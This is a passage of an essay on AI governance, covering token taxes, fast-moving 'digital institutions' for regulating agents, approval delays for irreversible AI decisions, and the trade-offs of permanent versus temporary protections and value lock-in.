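Governments that lose tax revenue from wages may have less money for their citizens and less reason to care about them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company that bills a customer 100 euros would owe 10 euros in tax. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, even if the data centre is abroad.

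Companies could under-report how many tokens they process, so Irwin and colleagues propose that the firms supplying the computing power check the numbers. If that failed, they propose applying a standard rate based on average use, and inspecting the model itself as a last resort. How to tax people who run models on their own machines remains an open problem.

The tax would raise money, but it would do little to slow automation. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced a clerk with AI would pay no tax on it. Even if the tax applied to the bank, a modest rate would rarely change its decision. If the clerk costs 40,000 euros a year and the AI costs 5,000, the tax would have to exceed 700 per cent before the clerk was cheaper.

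A token tax could also make the government dependent on AI companies, which is the danger it was meant to reduce. Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass it early, while they still have reason to answer to citizens. Sending the revenue directly to citizens would give them a reason to defend it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, though the governor cut the payment roughly in half in 2016 when the state was short of money.

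### Institutions that keep up with agents

Agents can settle on a convention before a regulator notices it. Trivedi and colleagues write that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and habits take months or years to change. They discuss "digital institutions", which would classify agents' behaviour as acceptable or not as quickly as agents act, and update those judgments as circumstances change. For instance, a payment network might suspend a new contract term within an hour if agents were using it to exclude people.

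Rules that change every hour would be almost impossible for people to follow or debate. If AI also decided which changes to make, an institution designed to control agents could end up governing people without their involvement.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) recommends mandatory delays and several stages of approval for AI decisions with large or irreversible consequences. It notes that finance, aviation and nuclear command already accept such limits. Delays can work alongside automated controls if software may impose only temporary measures and people must approve anything lasting. Stock exchanges already do something similar with trading pauses, which software triggers under rules that people write and revise. However, a harmful practice may become established while officials wait to vote.

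### When protections for people are permanent

A legislature that can pass these measures can also repeal them. If people gradually lose leverage, they could lose their protections just when they most need them. Permanent protections would avoid this, but they would lock in the judgment of whoever wrote them.

Suppose the cooperative requires a person to hear every appeal against a refused loan. If a simple majority can repeal the rule, and the chance of repeal is 10 per cent each decade, the rule has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century. If repeal takes three quarters of the members, and the chance of it falls to 1 per cent each decade, the rule's chance of lasting a century rises to 90 per cent. But the higher threshold would also protect a bad rule, such as one that let only people born in the town hear appeals.

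Constitutions contain both temporary and permanent limits on amendment. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 permanently forbids amendments that would remove its protection of human dignity or its democratic order, but it also states that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Any clause that depends on human judges and police also lasts only while enough of them uphold it. AI enforcers could uphold a permanent clause indefinitely.

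Permanent protections for people are especially hard to write because nobody knows what AI will become. A clause reserving every vote for humans forever would be hard to defend if some AIs turned out to be conscious, but without one, anyone able to make a million copies of an AI might gain a million votes. MacAskill recommends temporary rules for questions like this, which people do not yet know enough to decide well.

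Making an AI's values permanent can cause problems similar to those of making a law permanent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates people with personal AI assistants in a changing environment. Assistants with fixed values slowed their users' adaptation and could trap them in values that no longer suited their circumstances. Assistants that adapted did better. The simulation is deliberately simple. In practice, an assistant that follows its user's changing values may also follow changes caused by manipulation.

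Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting the means of change instead of particular outcomes. An institution could resist all change except from a few accepted sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that people might lock in only the minimisation of lock-in. For example, the cooperative could entrench its members' right to vote and let every lending rule expire after ten years.

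This eases the dilemma but does not remove it. Someone still has to decide who may vote and what counts as a free vote. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the means of change might require some of the same procedures as locking in specific values. Whoever gains control of an AI that protects elections could use it to keep a regime in power.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson points out that MacAskill's plan for keeping values open would require a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. People who fear permanent rule have good reason to hesitate before creating such a power. Enforcement by courts and officials in many countries would be less reliable but harder for one group to capture.

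A protection is most worth making permanent when it keeps several choices open at modest expense. A permanent duty to keep a few people who can judge loans by hand would let later members choose between manual and automated lending, whereas a permanent ban on automated lending would prevent them from using better software. If the duty proved unnecessary, they would have wasted some salaries, but without it they might have no practical way to return to manual lending.
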